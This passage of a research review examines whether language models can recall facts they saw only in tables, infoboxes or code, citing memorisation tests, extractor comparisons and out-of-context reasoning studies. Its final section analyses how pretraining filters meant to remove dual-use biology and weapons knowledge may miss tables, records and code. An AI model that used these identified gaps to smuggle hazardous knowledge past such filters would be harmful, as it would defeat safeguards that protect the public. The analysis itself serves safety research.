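Size made some difference between the two Pythia models, but it can't explain why Qwen did so much better than Llama and the larger Pythia. Qwen's advantage more likely comes from pretraining, which may have taught it to treat list entries and sentences alike. After practice in five forms, all four models scored at least 97% on the list prompt.

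Later Qwen models seem to have little trouble with direct questions. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models trained on one sentence repeated in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples. Qwen3-4B answered direct and reworded questions with high accuracy after training only on the repeated sentence.

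Training on repeated sentences wasn't enough to make a model use a fact reliably. Asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it, a model might describe the material's melting behaviour correctly but not conclude whether the container would stay solid. O'Neill and colleagues gave each answer one score for containing the right fact and another for answering the question. After training on repeated sentences, the fact score was 26 to 28 points higher than the answer score, and the gap was about the same in both sizes of model. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

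Combining facts also remains difficult for larger models. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, Qwen 2.5's accuracy on questions that combined two biomedical facts rose only from 8% with 1.5 billion parameters to 12% with 7 billion.

O'Neill's team also found that uniform training data can block recall of other facts. After learning 20 facts in sequence, models that had learned every fact from repeated sentences correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. The difference depended on how the model learned the later facts, not the earlier ones. When a model failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the original sentence, and most of its wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later.

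Records in a large database are just as uniform. But repeated sentences also changed the model's weights more than varied examples did, which could explain part of the forgetting, and real training would mix the records with other text.

The best evidence on the most capable models comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026). In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer, or the passage with a question at the end. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two in reverse, and the model had to get all four right.

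GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately, but only 11% to 12% when they could generate intermediate text first.

Rewording the questions had no significant effect in any of the 13 models. In Pythia, by contrast, a colon could reduce accuracy to zero. The remaining failures came mostly from questions asked in reverse and from rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 85% of the facts it had stored from the most popular pages but only 63% of those from the least popular. Facts that exist only in databases are mostly obscure, so models would probably have trouble recalling them too.

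Larger models stored more facts but still failed to recall some of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model hadn't stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. As the models grew, more of their errors involved facts that they had stored but couldn't recall.

These facts came from prose in a very well-known source, and the different wordings were all normal English questions. Going from a database row to an English question is a bigger change, and Calderon's results don't show that a frontier model can handle it. They do show that thinking helps most with facts the model has stored. In models designed for thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

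When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the components for one format in Gemma 2 9B, its accuracy at naming the country a landmark is in fell by 20% to 72% if it answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% if it reasoned first. The reasoning seemed to draw on components for other formats, which may explain why it helped.

A thinking model can write out several versions of a request before it answers, which could help it recall facts it saw only as structured data. If one version is "Tarnholt Lighthouse, architect:", the model has turned a question it couldn't answer into the format in which it learned the fact. Nobody has tested whether models do this with facts from databases, but it would need no new training, and Pythia needed only a change from a colon to "is" for recall.

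## Public tables and Wikipedia infoboxes

A model can only memorise a table that is in its training data. Most web training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers run each page through a program called an extractor, which removes menus, adverts and page code, and some extractors also remove tables.

### What extractors do to tables

Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, compared three common tools for extracting text from web pages. jusText generally removes tables, probably because it looks for full English sentences, partly by counting words such as "the" and "of", which are rare in table rows. Trafilatura tries to keep a table's layout but can lose the contents of its cells. Resiliparse keeps the cells, separated by spaces, but sometimes runs columns together. Among large public datasets, Nemotron-CC uses jusText, FineWeb uses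 Trafilatura and DCLM uses Resiliparse.

To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues collected pages that were likely to contain real data tables and ran all three extractors on them. They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on 20% table pages and 80% ordinary web text, and tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables:

| Extractor used on the table pages | Score |
|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 11.9 |
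| Trafilatura | 3.7 |
| jusText | 1.6 |
| No table pages, but twice as much training | 1.1 |

This test puts the table in the prompt, so it measures reading rather than recall. It does suggest that Resiliparse kept far more usable table content than jusText did, although the two extractors also treat the text around a table differently.

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) scored how closely extracted tables matched the structure of the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trafilatura got 0.341 and Resiliparse got 0.023. The paper's own extractor, which uses a small language model to decide which parts of a page to keep, got 0.739. Resiliparse comes last here but first in the other comparison, presumably because it turns tables into plain text with spaces, which scores poorly on structure even when every cell survives. Keeping the cells matters more for recall than keeping the structure.

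Extractors lose other content besides tables. On *WCXB* (2026), a test using many types of web page, Trafilatura kept 69.5% of the snippets it should have kept and Resiliparse kept 74.5%. The choice of extractor also affects which pages pass later quality filters. Li and colleagues found that 61% of the pages that passed did so with only one of the three extractors, so two developers can start from the same archive and end up with quite different sets of tables.

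### Infoboxes

An infobox is the panel of basic facts beside many Wikipedia articles. In the article's source text, it is a template with lines such as `architect = Ilse Marovec`. These lines resemble the key-value lines that Jang and colleagues' models learned to complete after practice, so infoboxes that remain in the training data may be one of the easier structured formats to learn from.

Many infoboxes and tables are lost when Wikipedia is turned into training data. According to Wikimedia Enterprise, most people who build such data flatten Wikipedia's source text with their own scripts and lose infoboxes and table structures. Wikimedia Enterprise has a reason to stress the problem, because it is promoting a dataset that keeps them, but published methods partly support its claim. *Building a Massive Corpus for Named Entity Recognition* (2019) deleted infoboxes and tables. *Wiki Dumps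 to Training Corpora* (2026) turns tables into plain text and drops the templates that it treats as non-essential. FineWiki, a dataset from Hugging Face, keeps infoboxes in a separate field, so a developer who trains only on the article text will leave them out.

Nobody seems to have published the share of infobox facts that end up in a typical model's training data. Scripts for removing infoboxes probably miss some, since *MegaWika 2* (2025) calls even detecting them "surprisingly complex" and needed manual work to list the templates each language edition uses.

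### Tables that models can recite

Popular datasets can also reach a model without passing through a web extractor, because people share them as CSV files (plain text with commas between the values) and print parts of them in programming notebooks. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised such files. They used four tests:

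1. Header: give the model the start of the file and ask for the rows that follow.
2. Row completion: give it several rows from a random place in the file and ask for the next one.
3. Feature completion: give it a whole row except for one distinctive value, and ask for that value.
4. First token: use the same prompt as for row completion, but check only the first token of the answer.

The reasoning is that measurements and names contain a lot of chance, so a model can't keep reproducing them exactly unless it has seen them. These are GPT-4's results on six datasets that were online before 2021:

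| Dataset | Next row correct | Missing value correct |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 89% | 94% (name) |
| Iris flowers | 92% | not tested |
| Wine | 51% | 74% (malic acid) |
| Diabetes | 32% | 97% (family-history score) |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0% | 0% (survey weight) |
| California Housing | 0% | 0.4% (median income) |

GPT-4 passed the header test on all six datasets, including the two where it failed on random rows. Bordt and colleagues note that notebooks often display a file's first few rows, so those rows probably appeared far more often in the model's training data. Dataset size may also matter, since California Housing has 20,640 rows and Iris has 150.

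A model can complete a row correctly without having memorised it. Many Iris rows are nearly identical, so a model can predict some of them. On a credit dataset available only to people who registered, GPT-4 completed two rows out of 250, and a correct row in one example was a duplicate made up entirely of −9s. Failing a test is also weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a table, because these prompts may not bring out what it memorised.

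In the diabetes results, GPT-4's main difficulty was finding the right row. It got the first token of the next row right in 95 of 250 cases and the complete row right in 79. So when it started a row correctly, it finished correctly about 83% of the time, even though a row has nine values. Each value helped it produce the next, much like the models trained on biographies in a fixed order.

### Newer models recite less

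Bordt and colleagues also tested five open models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Most could continue the opening rows of the popular datasets, but Iris was usually the only dataset they could reproduce from a random point.

*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on six open models. None completed a single row of Adult, and none completed more than 12 of 250 Titanic rows. On Iris, the scores ranged from 1 row to 182, and Qwen models had both the lowest and the highest. However, at least one of the tests must have been faulty, because every model scored zero on the first-token test for Iris, which is impossible for a model that completed 182 whole rows. The other zeros may therefore be less reliable than they look.

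Their own method uses multiple choice. The model either sees a row with a fifth of its columns hidden and picks the right values from five options, or picks the one real row out of five. They found signs of prior exposure in four of eight datasets, including cases that the recitation tests had missed. But they counted any score clearly better than random guessing as a sign of exposure, and a model can achieve such a score by knowing which values are common. Bordt and colleagues had already shown that GPT-3.5 could generate new, realistic rows of California Housing without copying any, so knowing what a table looks like is different from knowing what each row contains.

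Models show even weaker signs of having memorised less famous tables. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) found no memorised records from three surveys in GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of the surveys came out too late for most of these models to have seen them. The models recognised the third, a large public source called the American Community Survey, and could give some of its column names. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could reproduce the column names of a heart-disease dataset and write plausible rows, which is weaker evidence of memorisation than reproducing random rows exactly.

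### From a row to a question

In all these tests, the prompt includes part of the table and the model has to produce more of it, whereas a person asking a question usually gives only a name.

Bordt and colleagues' closest test of this was to ask GPT-4 whether particular Titanic passengers had survived. They listed each passenger's details as "feature = value", a different layout from the file's. GPT-4 was right 96% of the time. When they changed digits slightly and disguised the names, its accuracy fell to 82%, about as good as a simple statistical method (79%). GPT-4 therefore probably recognised many individual passengers and used what it remembered about them, even though the layout was new.

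GPT-3.5 could recite 78% of the Titanic rows but barely used them to predict who survived, since disguising the passengers lowered its accuracy only from 81% to 78%. (The two tests used different versions of the model.) Being able to recite a table evidently doesn't guarantee being able to use it. GPT-4's success is weak evidence that models can use facts found only in tables, because it was given most of each row and people have written a great deal of prose about who survived the Titanic.

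A small example shows why the name alone may not be enough. Suppose a harbour office's file has five columns:

`Tarnholt Lighthouse, 1931, 42, Ilse Marovec, granite`

The columns are the name, year of building, height in metres, architect and material. As with the fixed biographies, the model has to use the name only when predicting the value straight after it, here the year. Suppose the file lists 1,000 lighthouses, with 150 possible years and 60 possible heights spread evenly. There are then 9,000 combinations of year and height, and about 89% of lighthouses have one that no other lighthouse shares, so the year and height are enough to predict most architects.

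A model given the name could therefore recall the year most easily. To answer "Who designed the Tarnholt Lighthouse?", it might have to recite the row as far as the architect. If it got each of the three values right 90% of the time, it would name the right architect about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A model that can write out its reasoning could recite the row, but one that has to answer immediately may not be able to.

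Now suppose a heritage register lists the same lighthouse in another order:

`Tarnholt Lighthouse, Ilse Marovec, granite, 42, 1931`

| Value | What comes before it in the harbour file | What comes before it in the heritage register |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | name | name, architect, material, height |
| 42 | name, year | name, architect, material |
| Ilse Marovec | name, year, height | name |
| granite | name, year, height, architect | name, architect |

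The architect now comes right after the name in one of the tables, so the model could answer questions about both the year and the architect. The height and the material might also become easier to recall. The name is the only cue that comes before the height in both tables, so the model can use it to predict the height in either one. The model could still learn a separate shortcut for each table, so two column orders may not be enough. Neither table would help much with the reverse question, "What did Ilse Marovec design?", but a register of architects that put her name first might.

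Readable headings probably matter too. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes another group's finding that a model's earlier exposure to a dataset affects its results when the dataset has clues such as meaningful column names.

### Why better reading scores don't show better recall

One recent result suggests that tables can be very good training data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used small language models to rewrite web pages in various formats, then trained new models with 1.2 billion parameters on half rewritten and half original text. Training with pages rewritten as tables gave a score 18.72 points higher on SQuAD v2 than training on DCLM, the best ordinary web data the team tried. It gave a lower score on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene is likely to continue (7.66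 compared with 9.25).

Every SQuAD v2 question comes with a passage, so a model can do well without remembering anything from training. The rewriting instructions also specified a question and answer after each table, so the training data contained a huge number of examples of answering a question from the text just above it, which is what SQuAD v2 tests. When a different model did the rewriting, the gain was only 4.8 points.

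The fall on HellaSwag is also misleading. The original pages came from a high-quality part of FineWeb, not from DCLM, and a model trained on those pages alone scored 7.51, so adding tables hardly changed the score. But training on the rewritten pages alone lowered it to 6.05.

TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that normally come without a passage, is more relevant to recall. A model trained only on the rewritten pages scored 12.00, and one trained only on the originals scored 11.62. The rewritten pages weren't purely tables, so these similar scores don't establish that models learn facts about as well from tables as from prose. Each rewritten page was supposed to include a question and answer in ordinary language, and one of the published samples, about heart monitors, contains only sentences and no table.

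SQuAD can also test recall if researchers leave out the passages, as *Knowledgeless Language Models* did. The same test on models trained with tables would be more informative than the reading score.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have measured how well models answer ordinary questions about facts they saw only in tables. *RelationalFactQA* (2025) tests whether models can produce whole tables from memory, but it does not control the format in which they learned the facts.

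*CLADE* comes closer with its medical database. The odds that Qwen2.5-7B got a fact about a drug right were 3.7 times as high when the drug's Wikipedia article named the exact disease as when it named only the family of diseases. Naming only the family was no better than not mentioning the disease at all. This fits the idea that models learn such facts mostly from prose. But diseases missing from the articles may also be covered less everywhere else, and nobody knows whether Qwen trained on the database.

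*NanoKnow* sorts questions by whether the answer appears in a small model's open training data. An easy first step would be to sort these questions further, by whether the answer appears in a sentence or only in a table. But the data comes from FineWeb, which uses Trafilatura to extract text from web pages, and this has already damaged or removed some of the tables.

Putting invented tables into the training data would give a clearer answer. Bordt and colleagues say they would have preferred to insert datasets at random themselves. Such an experiment could work like this:

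1. Invent 3,000 lighthouses and choose their years, heights, architects and materials independently at random.
2. Put 1,000 of them in a CSV file, describe another 1,000 in sentences equally often, and leave the rest out.
3. Mix both kinds of text into ordinary training data, with practice questions about half of the lighthouses in each of the two included groups.
4. For the other lighthouses, ask the model to continue a row, to give a value from the name alone in the file's layout, and to answer an ordinary question, both immediately and after reasoning.
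5. Train another model with the same number of exposures, but divide them between two column orders.

The lighthouses left out would be the control, and those described in sentences would allow a comparison with prose. If the second column order improved answers about architects but not recitation of the rows, the original model must have stored the architects without connecting them properly to the lighthouses' names.

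## Facts and functions learned from code

A table contains the value that someone might ask about, but a program may contain only its effects. If a short program applies an unknown function to 19 and prints 6, the reader has to guess the rule from that result. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained on thousands of such results could state the rule, and found that it often could. Recalling a value written in a program looks easier, but it depends on different abilities, and a model that can do one can't necessarily do the other.

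### Nineteen functions without descriptions

Their Functions task uses 19 simple functions on whole numbers, such as adding 14, or dividing by 4 and rounding down. Each function has a random six-letter name. A training example is a short Python program that imports a function and prints its output for one input, followed by the output itself. For example, one program prints `kwoats(-75)`, and the output is −19, which fits dividing by 4 and rounding down. The training data contains no description of what `kwoats` does.

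The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times, with new names and examples each time. Each run made one pass through 96,000 examples. About half were of this simple kind, so each function appeared with each input from −99 to 98 about 13 times. The other half combined some of the functions, for example by applying one to the output of another. No example trained the model to describe a function, in Python or in English.

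These are the average probabilities that the models gave to the right answer:

| What the model had to do | After training | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the function's definition in Python | 43% | 3% |
| Choose the right English description from five | 74% | 20% |
| Find an input that produces a given output | 60% | 11% |

For the baseline, the researchers asked about a different function but still counted the original function's answer as correct. A model that replied "adds 14" to every function name would score the same in both columns. This baseline is stricter than using an untrained model, which often refuses to answer.

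The models were much worse at applying two functions in a row when they had practised this only with other functions. They beat the baseline by 6 points according to the paper's text and by 15 according to one of its charts.

Choosing an answer is easier than producing one, so the 74% doesn't mean that English was easier than Python. Correcting for a one-in-five chance of guessing right lowers the score to about 68%, and the models could also have ruled out some options without knowing the answer. None of the questions asked the models to write their own description in English, which might well be harder than either test.

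The questions also resembled the training data. Each began with the import line used in training, and the instructions still described the model as a Python interpreter. Jang and colleagues found that small cues like these can determine whether a model recalls a fact, so the models might do worse if someone asked what `kwoats` does without these cues.

Results varied a lot between functions. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they seem to have learned that the function adds a number but not which one. Yet in a separate experiment they did well on functions with much larger numbers, such as x + 883. Treutlein and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and warn that another set of runs might give different results for individual functions.

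They didn't train GPT-4 on this task because of the cost. On their other four tasks, which included identifying a city from its distances to other cities, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

### Why inferring a rule differs from recalling a value

The fine-tuned models probably worked out the rules during training, not when they answered. GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning did worse overall than the fine-tuned models when it was given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and couldn't write out its reasoning. If a model can't find the rule from examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to find it by recalling examples from training without writing them out.

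Out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion by reasoning that doesn't appear in the prompt or the model's written answer. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), by one of the researchers on the Functions task, describes related results, including one from 2025 in which a model trained to make risky financial choices, without any mention of risk, later described itself as risk-loving.

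A follow-up by Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, suggests that this learning may be simpler than it looks. They repeated the Functions task with Google's Gemma 3 12B, but kept the model itself fixed. They trained only a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to the model's internal state wherever the function's made-up name appeared. With this vector, the model could answer questions about what the function 3x + 2 does.

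Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a concept for such a rule, and that training only has to connect the new name to it. But the connection isn't a simple copy, since the vectors they trained barely resembled the difference between the model's internal states for a function's real and made-up names. Repeated runs also produced quite different vectors.

If they are right, we can infer little about an obscure fact from the Functions results. A model can already describe "multiply by 3 and add 2", but it has no concept of Ilse Marovec, so it would have to store her name as well as connect it to the lighthouse. A country code is more like a function, because the model only has to connect `"DE"` to a country it already knows.

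The same difference may explain why the models could invert functions, while models trained on triples usually couldn't reverse a fact. Treutlein and colleagues think their models used what they already knew about inverting functions. There is no similar general rule for getting from an architect's name to her lighthouse.

The function models also had far more evidence to learn from than models usually have for a constant, which may appear in only one file. Each question had about 5,000 relevant training examples with many different inputs, and only the function's name indicated which rule to apply.

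Even with plenty of examples, success depended on how Wang and colleagues trained the model. When they added LoRA weights to a single early layer, the model could answer questions about the function, but when they added them to every layer, it almost always failed. They suspect it overfitted the training examples. Pretraining also changes every layer, but its data is much more varied, so it may not have the same problem.

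In *Connecting the Dots*, the task closest to learning a constant is Parity Learning. The training programs import constants such as `X1`, `X2` and `X3`, each either 0 or 1, and print whether the sum of several is odd or even. They never print a constant by itself. When asked for the value of `X2`, the GPT-3.5 models gave the right answer an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. So a model can learn to report a constant's value without seeing it stated, at least when there are only two possible values and up to 32,000 training examples.

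### Constants, dictionaries and settings

Ordinary programs state most of their constants directly. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes JSON records, dictionaries and similar structures as saturating a large collection of public code, so most models have had plenty of practice with their layout. But some kinds of constant are much more useful than others for answering questions:

| Kind | Example | Main difficulty |
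|---|---|---|
| Country code | `"DE": "Germany"` | Prose gives it too, so a right answer proves little |
| Physical constant | `c = 299792458` | The same, and "c" can mean almost anything |
| Dictionary entry | `"Tarnholt Lighthouse": "Ilse Marovec"` | The relation may appear only at the top |
| Setting | `timeout: 30` | Other programs use the same name with other values |

Settings are probably the hardest facts in code to recall. Thousands of files contain a `timeout`, so a model learns which values are common. To learn that a particular program waits 30 seconds, it has to connect the value to the program's name, which may appear only in another file.

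A dictionary entry looks more promising because, as in a separate triple, the lighthouse's name comes right before the architect's. The word "architect" may appear only in the dictionary's name, such as `LIGHTHOUSE_ARCHITECTS`, which can be as far from the entry as a table's header is from a row. But the entries all share a layout, and after some practice that layout might work as well as Wu and colleagues' meaningless token.

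Programs can also repeat a fact in several forms. A developer might write a test that looks up the Tarnholt Lighthouse and checks that the answer is Ilse Marovec. The test gives the model a second context for the fact without stating it in an English sentence.

### Prose inside code files

Code is rarely free of ordinary language. This short function contains a docstring, which is a description that programmers put at the start of a function:

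```python
def tarnholt_height():
    """Return the height of the Tarnholt Lighthouse in metres."""
    return 42
```

The docstring contains the lighthouse's name and the relation in plain English, and the value follows one line later, so together they read almost like a question and its answer. A comment can contain the whole fact as a sentence, such as "The Tarnholt Lighthouse is 42 metres tall". The fact is then no longer structured-only, even though it appears only in a code file.

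Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) note in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that source code often contains comments and other natural-language text. They left this text in their training data, and speculate that pairing code with a description of what it does may be important to how training on code helps with other tasks.

Collections of code also include whole documents. For *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) filtered a large public collection called the Stack, which left 139 billion tokens of code and 180 billion tokens in markup languages such as Markdown and HTML. Markdown is the usual format for README files, which introduce a project to its users. A further 21.4 billion tokens came from sources such as programming notebooks, descriptions of code changes and Stack Exchange discussions. A model that learns a fact from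 "code" may therefore have learned it from prose.

### Testing a fact that appears only in code

An experiment on plain constants would have to separate the code from this prose. It could follow the same plan as the one for tables, but with these groups of invented lighthouses:

| What the model reads about each lighthouse | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| A dictionary entry with no comments | The main test |
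| The same fact in JSON or a database command | Do other kinds of code work as well? |
| The entry and a program that checks it | Does a second piece of code help? |
| The entry and a comment stating the fact | How much does prose in the file help? |
| A sentence only | Does prose work better than code? |
| Nothing | How often does the model guess correctly? |

Every group except the last should have the same number of exposures. The researchers should also search the rest of the training data for the invented names, in case a README file or docstring reveals the answer.

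Experimenters who train a model on a file of lighthouses and their architects should choose the architects at random. If one architect had designed most of the lighthouses, the model might name her for the others too, and some of those answers would be right by luck. *Generalization or Hallucination?*, which tested five language models, attributes both correct generalisation and false conclusions to a tendency to associate concepts, even those with no causal link.

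The practice questions need a control as well. One model could practise answering questions about lighthouses from every group, and another only about those described in sentences. The second model's practice is closer to ordinary training, where most questions are about facts that also appear in prose. If only the first model could answer questions about dictionary entries it hadn't practised, the practice must have taught it how to get facts out of code.

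The ordinary questions in the test should contain no import line or other sign of Python, because such cues might help the model recall the fact.

### More code and general knowledge

Developers include a lot of code even in general-purpose models. According to Aryabumi and colleagues, it made up 4.5% of the training data for Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. To measure its effect, they trained models with 470 million parameters from scratch on 200 billion tokens, with different shares of code, and tested them on Natural Questions and TriviaQA:

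| Share of code | Tokens of text | Change in knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 billion | – |
| 25% | 150 billion | −3.4% |
| 75% | 50 billion | −31% |
| 100% | None | −86% |

The changes are relative to the score of the model trained without code. Each extra token of code replaced a token of text, so the changes don't show that code itself harms knowledge. The model with 25% code was trained on a quarter less text than the model without code, but its score was only slightly lower.

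The model trained only on code reached 14% of the text-only score. Its correct answers could have come from comments and other text in the code files, or from lucky guesses, so the score isn't clear evidence that the model used facts learned from code to answer prose questions.

The paper's best-known result, by contrast, is that adding code raised the knowledge score by 4.2%, but this happened only in the best of several training recipes, where the model trained first on half code and half text, then on mostly text. The model that trained on half code throughout scored about 15% below the text-only model. Code also seemed to help in a short final phase of training on high-quality data. That phase raised the knowledge score by 10.1% when 20% of the data was code and by 3.1% when none was.

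Petty and colleagues tried to separate the effect of adding code from the effect of losing text. In one set of models they kept the total amount of data fixed, and in another they kept the text fixed at 132 billion tokens and added code. They report that more code can lower scores on tests of real-world knowledge, but that it helps with arithmetic and with tasks that require formally structured output.

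We can't tell from these averages whether a model learned a particular fact from code and could then answer a prose question about it. Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions correctly when trained without code and 208 when trained with it. It might have gained 40 correct answers and lost 32, and all 40 might rely on facts it had read in prose but could now recall more easily. The average could also fall even if the model learned ten facts from code, because it might lose 40 others by reading less text.

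The choice of questions makes this worse, because Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly ask about things people have written about in prose. They contain few facts, if any, that a model could have found only in code.

Tracing individual facts would give better evidence. Researchers could find questions whose answers appear in the training data only in code, delete the lines containing those answers and retrain the model. They would need a control model trained without a similar number of unrelated lines. If the first model could no longer answer the questions and the control still could, the facts must have come from the code.

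## What removing only the prose would leave behind

Deleting text and retraining can show where a model learned a fact. Some developers use the same method to keep models ignorant of dangerous topics. The best-documented attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology, which could help people make either medicines or weapons, and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models did much worse on questions about the topic, but the researchers didn't test how well their filter recognised tables or records.

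### A filter for one area of biology

The filter had up to two steps:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of papers on the topic. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the web pages.
2. A classifier, a small model trained to recognise the topic, read the remaining documents and decided which to delete. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this step and deleted them all.

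The models had 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of documents from the first phase and 9.4% from the second. The researchers kept the amount of training the same for every model. These are the scores in per cent, where guessing would give about 25 in the first three rows:

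| Test | No filter | Keywords only | Keywords, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology topic, choosing from four options | 42.97 | 35.37 | 35.25 |
| Biology topic, options not shown | 36.34 | 24.44 | 25.74 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.92 | 43.21 | 43.91 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05 | 55.53 | 57.37 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the researchers hid the options and compared the probability that the model gave to each answer. When the models could see the options, they scored above the 25% expected from guessing, but the options contain clues. In the original test, picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time. O'Brien's team left out the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remain.

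### Which formats the filters examined

The training data for these models included no collection of code, but it almost certainly contained tables. The web pages came from DCLM, whose extractor keeps table cells, and the second phase added Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Exchange.

A keyword search doesn't need sentences, so it should catch a long table full of technical names. It would miss a short record with only one of the listed terms, or a record that identifies its subject by a number.

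O'Brien and colleagues report that the keyword search found 98% of the relevant documents in their tests. This figure shows only how well the search finds scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. One test also included relevant web pages, but the researchers had drawn these from pages the search had already flagged, so it couldn't have missed any. They acknowledge that they didn't measure the filter's accuracy on the actual training data.

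The classifier may be a bigger problem for structured data, because it can let through a table that the keywords caught. The researchers knew that a classifier trained on papers might do badly on other kinds of text, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, but not as tables, records or code. They also added about 75,000 labelled web pages, which may have included some tables.

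In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Their classifier scored every document, presumably including any tables and code. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. The models predicted code about as well as before, but that doesn't show that the filter could find dangerous facts in code.

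Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on a language model's answers to science questions. A large model following written instructions did best. But when they added it as a second step in filtering real data, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the generated answers. Tables and code differ from those answers even more.

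Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering could suit structured data, because a filter could delete one cell or constant and keep the rest of the file.

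The paper's classifier labels a token partly from the words around it, and a table cell often has few useful words nearby. The training text was also selected from FineWeb, whose extractor damages many tables. The paper's main text reports no separate test on tables, records or code.

*DETER* (2026) filters medical text and also uses suppression, which trains the model to become worse at predicting the documents a classifier scores as most medical. According to the paper, documents the filter misses stay in ordinary training. If the classifier didn't recognise a table as medical, the table would escape suppression too.

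Reports on released models tend to give less detail. The account of filtering in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers duplicates, sexual or otherwise unsuitable content and personal data. It leaves detection of "individual harms" for the future and doesn't mention tables, records or code. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) complain that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered. They also cite a report in which OpenAI found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, one of its downloadable models. Structured copies might have contributed to that result, but so might many other things.

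### Prose about other subjects remains

Suppose a developer wants a model not to know who designed the Tarnholt Lighthouse, and deletes all the prose that names the architect. The training data still contains many sentences about who designed other buildings, along with questions and answers about them. From these, the model can learn what an architect is, how people ask about architects and how to get from a building's name to its architect. If the triple (Tarnholt Lighthouse, architect, Ilse Marovec) is still in the data, the model only has to memorise it.

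Models answered questions about held-out facts under roughly these conditions. T5 had been trained on questions about other films, and varied biographies of "celebrities" helped a model answer questions about people with only one biography. Request forms also carried over from some facts to others. Deleting the prose about a single fact does not prevent such transfer.

Small amounts of leftover text can matter too. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from short phrases in English web pages. But learning French is a weak comparison for learning facts, because every phrase helps with the language as a whole, while a model can't learn who designed one lighthouse from a sentence about another.

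Rathi and Radford's experiment with faulty labels is more relevant. They flipped some of their classifier's decisions at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A filter that couldn't recognise tables would miss them every time rather than at random, so some facts would survive intact while others disappeared completely, and an average accuracy figure wouldn't show this.

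### Reasons to expect little recall

Many facts have few structured copies, and extractors remove or damage some of those before training. Other copies identify the subject or the value only by a code, so the model would have to connect several records to use them.

Some evidence also suggests that O'Brien's filter left little usable knowledge behind. If the filtered model had memorised many facts that it couldn't retrieve, practice with questions might have raised its score more than the unfiltered model's. The researchers trained both models on 98,764 multiple-choice examples from a general collection, after removing any that their keyword search flagged. On the biology questions, the filtered model improved from 33.9% to 35.8% and the unfiltered model from 43.6% to 45.6%, so the gap hardly changed. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

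This is only moderately reassuring. The practice examples mostly covered other fields, whereas the models that learned facts through a meaningless token needed practice with the same relation. The biology questions also came from scientific papers, and many of the facts they test may never have appeared in a table or database.

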